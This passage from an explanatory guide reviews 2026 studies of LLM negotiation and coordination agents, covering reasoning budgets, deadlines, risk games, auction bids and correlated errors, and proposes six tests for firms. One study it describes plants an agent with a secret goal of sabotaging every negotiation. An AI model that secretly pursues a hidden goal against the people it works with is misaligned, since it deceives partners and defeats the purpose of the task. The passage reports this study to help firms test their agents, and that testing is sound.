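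Among the nine models in the wider study, those in the weakest tier took an average of 2.75 rounds to reach agreement, and those in the strongest took 3.25. A researcher who treated a stronger model as a stand-in for more reasoning would have concluded the opposite about speed, that reasoning slows agreement down.

The measured benefit also depends on counting delay in rounds. Low effort took 2.95 rounds and high effort took 2.53, so high effort saves clock time only if each round takes less than about 17% longer than at low effort.

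The same study tested the effect of letting agents talk by running 2,160 negotiations in which the nine models could only make, accept or reject numerical offers. Without messages, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible profit fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, so messages helped a little. They also changed how buyer and seller split the profit, in a direction that depended on the model. Without messages, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played both sides, but fell from 51.4% to 45.9% with Gemini-3-Flash. A firm that lets its agent chat may therefore lose some profit, and it can find out only by testing its own model in its own role.

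A stronger agent didn't always earn more for its owner in these results. Copies of the same model bargained with each other, so a weaker buyer had the advantage of a weaker seller. When the researchers doubled the retail price, GPT-4o-mini earned an expected $2,782 as a buyer, counting its failed and loss-making deals, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. However, the GPT-4o-mini pairs secured only 79% of the possible joint profit, compared with 98% for the GPT-5.2 pairs. In a separate test at the original price, where the seller was always GPT-5.2, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

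### When reasoning uses up the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, measured delay in seconds. Two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with several terms, such as salary, bonus and start date. They have 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the clock runs while they speak, at 150 words a minute. Some agents learn the time limit only at the start. Others also see the remaining time at every turn. Each figure below covers 300 negotiations:

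| Model | Deals, told the limit once | Deals, told the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The last two rows compare the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 tokens before each message and ran out of time after very few turns. If it generates 50 tokens a second and then speaks 90 words, it needs 50 seconds to reason and 36 to speak, so a 240-second negotiation ends before the third message is complete. On a computer ten times as fast, the same reasoning would take 5 seconds. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the model's reasoning, but a firm with a real deadline would still have lost the deal.

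GPT-5.1-chat-latest had a different problem. It could negotiate well enough, but it didn't adjust to a deadline when it wasn't shown the remaining time. When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, it reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, even with only five messages. Showing it the remaining time barely changed the offers it made, but raised the odds of acceptance about sixfold for an offer of the same value under the same deadline.

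A vague reminder at each turn that the deadline was approaching worked better still, even though it didn't include the time left. This suggests that the agents mainly needed a prompt to start making concessions or accept an offer already made, rather than the exact time.

Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. This extra reasoning raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, more than the countdown did in the same batch of tests. It raised GPT-4.1's rate from 43.3% to 55.7%, less than the countdown did. GPT-5-mini's rate did not improve. When the researchers stopped counting speaking time against GPT-5-mini, it reached deals in at least 95% of ordinary negotiations, but in only 21% to 60% when it had to track the time.

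### Correct answers and unchanged choices

More reasoning can improve a decision only if the agent acts on its conclusions. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, examined this with a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability p.

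An equal share of the target is 20 units, so players who each contribute that share keep 20 of their 40. If nobody contributes, players keep an average of 0.9 × 40 = 36 at a risk of 10%, but only 4 at a risk of 90%. The group should therefore switch from contributing nothing to contributing 120 when the risk passes 50%.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When copies of one model played together, all except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and Grok contributed much more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution lowers the player's own payoff and benefits nobody.

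The cooperation rate is especially misleading in this game. Grok's groups reached the target every time, but they continued contributing after passing it and kept an average of only 5.0 units each, compared with a best possible average of 25.5 across all risk levels. Qwen3-235B contributed nearly its full share, then almost always gave nothing in the last round. Its groups reached the target in only 2% of games and kept an average of 10.9 units each.

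In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which plan would earn more on average: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might reasonably contribute when the risk is 10%, even though it knows that keeping the money earns more on average, but risk aversion can't explain contributions at zero risk.

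The original prompt did not state a goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own final payment mattered, and removed wording that suggested a duty to contribute, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk, the easiest case, but still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed its contributions in line with the payoffs, giving 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

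Huynh and colleagues tested five models but did not vary their reasoning effort. The two that earned least were versions without extended reasoning, but they also came from different companies than the other three, so we can't tell whether reasoning would have helped them. The five are the most recent models in any of the six studies, and the researchers chose them as the kind a firm might run in large numbers. None of the studies varied the reasoning effort of the strongest models of late 2026, so the specific rates may already be out of date for those models.

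The study also mixed models within groups, which separates an agent's own payoff from the group's. All players in a group face the same total contribution and the same risk of catastrophe, so those who contribute less end the game with more on average, unless the catastrophe is certain. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen gave nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall.

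Huynh and colleagues then simulated populations in which agents tend to copy whichever model earns more. With six agents, all at one table, copying favored Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, the models that copying favored reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents meeting at random tables, copying instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. A firm that judges its agent only by whether it beats the others at the same table may therefore choose the one most likely to make them all miss the target.

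## Testing whether a shortened calculation can be relied on

An agent that cuts its calculation short can do well with the partners it happens to meet and still fail when the market changes. Firm A can look for such failures before it signs anything by running six tests, which start with simple conditions and add complications. It should set the pass mark, including the largest single loss it can bear, before running the tests, because it may be tempted to choose a lenient mark after seeing the results.

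### Step 1: Compare the agent with exact answers

With three firms, A can calculate the best partition and the exact shares, then count how often its shortened method leads to a different choice and how much each error costs. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar test in simulation, comparing a greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at each step, with a search of every possibility, and sampled Shapley values with exact ones.

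When A tests the shortcut on fewer firms, it also has to reduce the computing budget. If its software can value 1,000 alliances before the deadline, it can value all 511 possible alliances of nine firms, so a test with nine firms never triggers the shortcut. Small tests also miss some problems; for example, a test with five firms can't include a contract that needs seven.

An exact answer can also help A find the cause of an error. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain over a price with a simulated partner. They knew the partner's price limit, urgency and bargaining style, so they could calculate a reference strategy. They then compared an agent that had to infer these traits with one given the correct probabilities and one given the traits themselves.

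Suppose the reference strategy earns 10 on average and these three agents earn 6, 7 and 9. Poor inference accounts for a loss of 1, since correct probabilities raise the payoff from 6 to 7. Another 2 is lost to uncertainty that only more information could remove. The last 1 is lost by bargaining badly even with full knowledge of the partner.

### Step 2: Give the agent more computation

For larger problems without an exact answer, A can use more computation and see which choices change. In an invented example, A repeats 200 past decisions with four times the computation, and 30 choices change. A then checks those changes with a much longer calculation and finds that 24 are improvements.

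| Changed choices | Gain or loss from each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 23 better | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| 1 better | +9 | +9 |
| 6 worse | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| All 30 | | +12.4 |

The short calculation therefore loses an average of 12.4/200 = 0.062 per decision. If the larger budget costs an extra 0.1 per decision, A does better on average with the short calculation. But if a single loss above 5 would make A miss a loan payment, A can't rely on the short calculation, because one of its choices lost 9.

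The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If each of the 24 improvements were worth 1, the short calculation would lose an average of 0.114 per decision, which is more than the penalty for the extra computation, even though its largest single loss would be only 1.

Even the conclusion about the average depends on one case. If two improvements, rather than one, had each been worth 9, the total would have been 21.2, more than the 20 that A loses by doing the extra computation. One such case in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36, at 95% confidence, so A needs to test more decisions before it can trust the average.

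Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, varied the budget of six small reasoning models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, that chose bids in auctions. Each model saw what an item was worth to it and five or seven possible bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. The best bid has the highest value of

chance of winning × (value of the item − bid)

For an item worth 100, a bid of 60 that wins half the time earns 20 on average, while a bid of 80 that wins 90% of the time earns 18. A simple calculator can find the best bid, so the researchers could measure how far each model fell short of it. They built 216 scenarios from eBay prices and another 216 from a simulated advertising market, and showed the options in three orders.

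The table gives the eBay results. "Gap closed" is the model's improvement over answering without reasoning, as a share of the improvement needed to match the calculator. The last three columns break down the loss that remains at 768 tokens.

| Model | Gap closed, 256 tokens | Gap closed, 768 tokens | Gap closed, up to 4,096 tokens | Loss from unfinished reasoning | Loss from arithmetic | Loss from passing over the best bid |
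|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | −9% | 85% | 99% | 46% | 5% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15% | 42% | 91% | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 72% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 66% | 100% | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 72% | 100% | 79% | 3% | 18% |
| Granite-8B | 3% | 65% | not tested | 17% | 22% | 61% |

Comparing only two budgets can be misleading. DeepSeek-8B captured 75.4% of the best possible profit with 64 tokens and 75.8% with 256, so quadrupling its budget made almost no difference. But with 768 tokens it captured 95.0%. A should therefore try several budgets, including one much larger than it would normally use.

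For the Qwen models, most of the loss came from the short budget and disappeared when the models could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens. The short budget saved very little, since the longer reasoning cost about a cent per decision and the smallest expected profit at stake was $1.75.

Phi-4-mini usually worked out the right bid and then gave a different answer. The researchers had asked for its answer before it marked its reasoning as finished. When they ended the reasoning before asking, the same 768 tokens closed 84% of the gap instead of 42%. An operator who looked only at the score might have given the model more computation instead of fixing how the question was asked.

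Some models also failed to choose the best bid after they had finished reasoning. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models were the highest bid on the menu 40% to 48% of the time, compared with about 18% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong bids. The highest bid is the most likely to win but leaves the least profit. Across all six models, wrong answers at 768 tokens cost 7% to 17% of the profit the calculator would have earned.

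Khaleti and colleagues also wrote software that compared each answer with the numbers in the model's reasoning and flagged any disagreement. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's choices closed 84% to 100% of the gap. A delivery firm could use the same check to choose which decisions a person should review, though the study did not include the cost of that review. It also did not test larger models, which may make these mistakes less often.

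Raising the budget can't reveal an error that every budget shares, such as simulations that never include a betrayal.

### Step 3: Repeat, reword and reorder the question

A should get the same answer when it repeats a question, lists C before B, or states the payoffs in cents instead of dollars. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging

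(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed.

Suppose one agent always solves the same eight tasks out of ten, while another solves each task in four runs out of five. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A can work around the first agent's failures by giving the other two tasks to someone else. But an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the comparison with exact answers.

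The more runs there are, the less likely it is that all of them succeed. If each run independently succeeds 90% of the time, five runs in a row all succeed only 59% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses the stricter measure of success on every run, and separately tests the effects of rewording and of software faults.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. This can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording 200 questions corrects 10 answers and makes 10 others wrong, the ratio is still 1, although 20 answers have changed. A should also count how many answers change.

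The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs and five rewordings of each task. Newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and many models handled software faults better than reworded requests.

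Their overall reliability score leaves out harmful actions. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

### Step 4: Insert rare, costly betrayals

A can take ordinary deals from its records and add a simulated partner that, for example, keeps nine small agreements and breaks the tenth, which is worth far more. A should record whether its agent notices the warning signs and changes its decision, and how much it loses. The test should also include offers that A ought to refuse, as well as honest partners who bargain hard, to reveal false alarms.

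*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows why noticing and deciding need separate measures. Five language-model agents negotiated projects with five terms each, and a deal needed four votes. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. Each group played a series of 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran ten series per condition. After each game, the agents updated their trust scores for one another.

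The agents usually identified the saboteur. By the fifth game, between 82.5% and 100% of the honest agents' assessments gave it the lowest score in the main setting, where two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers. Another setting had only one hard bargainer. These are the agreement rates when Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning on, played every role. The ranges cover three ways of calculating trust:

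| What the agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without instructions | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Random scores with instructions | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| The same trust scores as in the second row, with instructions | 49.0–50.0% | 61.5–66.0% |
| Trust scores formed and used with instructions | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

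Every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur. Accurate trust scores alone did not help the agents find that deal. When there was one hard bargainer, instructions on how to use the same scores raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. When there were two, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less from the instructions.

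Many games failed because a hard bargainer rejected a good deal while holding out for a better one. The saboteur was already voting no, so this second rejection blocked the deal. The hard bargainers usually knew whom to distrust, but they rarely recognized in their reasoning (0.8% of these cases) that their own vote was decisive.

A high agreement rate does not prove that the agents negotiated well. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals a party accepted less than it would have had with no agreement.

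The saboteur obstructed in every game, so the agents had plenty of evidence against it. A partner that cheats once in a hundred deals would be much harder to identify, and A would have to test that case separately.

### Step 5: Vary the partners

Copies of A's own agent are the easiest partners to test, but they share its habits. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate with copies of themselves, other models and business students. In a job negotiation, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for pairs of students. But the same model was among the leaders when it competed with other models over several terms at once. The first test measured the joint gain, while the second used different scenarios and measured each side's share, so neither result can replace the other.

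de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, varied both the partners and the competition. They built nine kinds of negotiator for a simulated freight market, including fixed rules, search, optimization and two kinds of machine learning. Every shipper bargained with every carrier, and a matching procedure then gave each shipper at most one carrier. An agent could therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

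The researchers ran the balanced market, which had nine agents on each side, 400 times. To create scarcity, they removed two agents from one side and ran the market 12 times for each of the 36 possible pairs. The table shows how often six of the carriers got a job and their average margin over the route's reference price, with the margin counted as zero when they got no job.

| Carrier's method | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
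|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger agent | 79%, $98.50 | 84%, $111.90 | 62%, $65.10 |
| Optimization | 80%, $83.50 | 91%, $113.80 | 69%, $64.40 |
| Search | 69%, $71.40 | 82%, $115.20 | 23%, $30.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals | 62%, $90.40 | 84%, $142.00 | 16%, $40.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals | 92%, $28.70 | 93%, $35.50 | 92%, $36.40 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$45.80 | 93%, −$18.50 | 94%, −$62.10 |

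The agent trained without rivals earned the most when carriers were scarce, but it got a job only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce. Testing in a single market would not have revealed this difference. Even when shippers were scarce, the first agent's average margin was about the same as that of the agent trained with rivals, which worked almost six times as often. Idle trucks cost nothing in the simulation, so a real firm with loans to repay might still prefer the agent that worked more often.

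The agent trained with rivals earned $788 on average as a shipper in the balanced market, while the other eight earned between $1,039 and $1,125. During training it had only one negotiation at a time, and the input describing its other negotiations always had the same neutral value. The researchers kept that value in the tournament, so the agent could not take its other options into account. They think this explains its poor deals, but they did not retrain it to check.

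They also tested nine open language models against three of the other negotiators. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the optimization and imitation agents and won none. DeepSeek-R1 70B got a job on only 2.5% of days because its reasoning usually exceeded a 90-second limit on the researchers' workstation. As a carrier, it still scored significantly better than the fixed-rules agent, because an agent that did nothing earned zero and the fixed-rules agent lost money. These are older models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

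None of the tournament's agents adapted to its opponents, so A also needs to face partners that have larger budgets or search for weaknesses in its program. A should record its worst result against these partners as well as its average. A failed search doesn't prove that no weakness exists, because another partner may search better. In the trust experiment, agents identified a saboteur running on Gemini in 97% to 99% of assessments, but one running on Grok in only 89% to 96%.

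### Step 6: Run a whole population

If many firms use the same software, they may make errors at the same time. Suppose 20 firms each misjudge an alliance on 5% of days. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least ten firms are wrong on the same day is about one in 90 million. If they all make the same errors, every firm is wrong on one day in 20. Testing a single firm would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

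More copies do little to correct a shared error. If every pair of agents has an error correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between runs of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten copies made correct forecasts 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

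Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. The correlation between models was 0.396, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a stronger correlation between two capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. A therefore has to measure how often the agents fail together, because it can't infer this from the number of suppliers.

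Agents can also make individually reasonable choices that clash. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models playing coordination games were much better than people at choosing the same action, but much worse at choosing different ones. Copies of A's agent might easily agree to open a shared depot and then all send their vans to its loading bay at eight in the morning. To detect this problem, A has to run the copies together in a simulated city where the depot has limited space, and record the worst days as well as the average.
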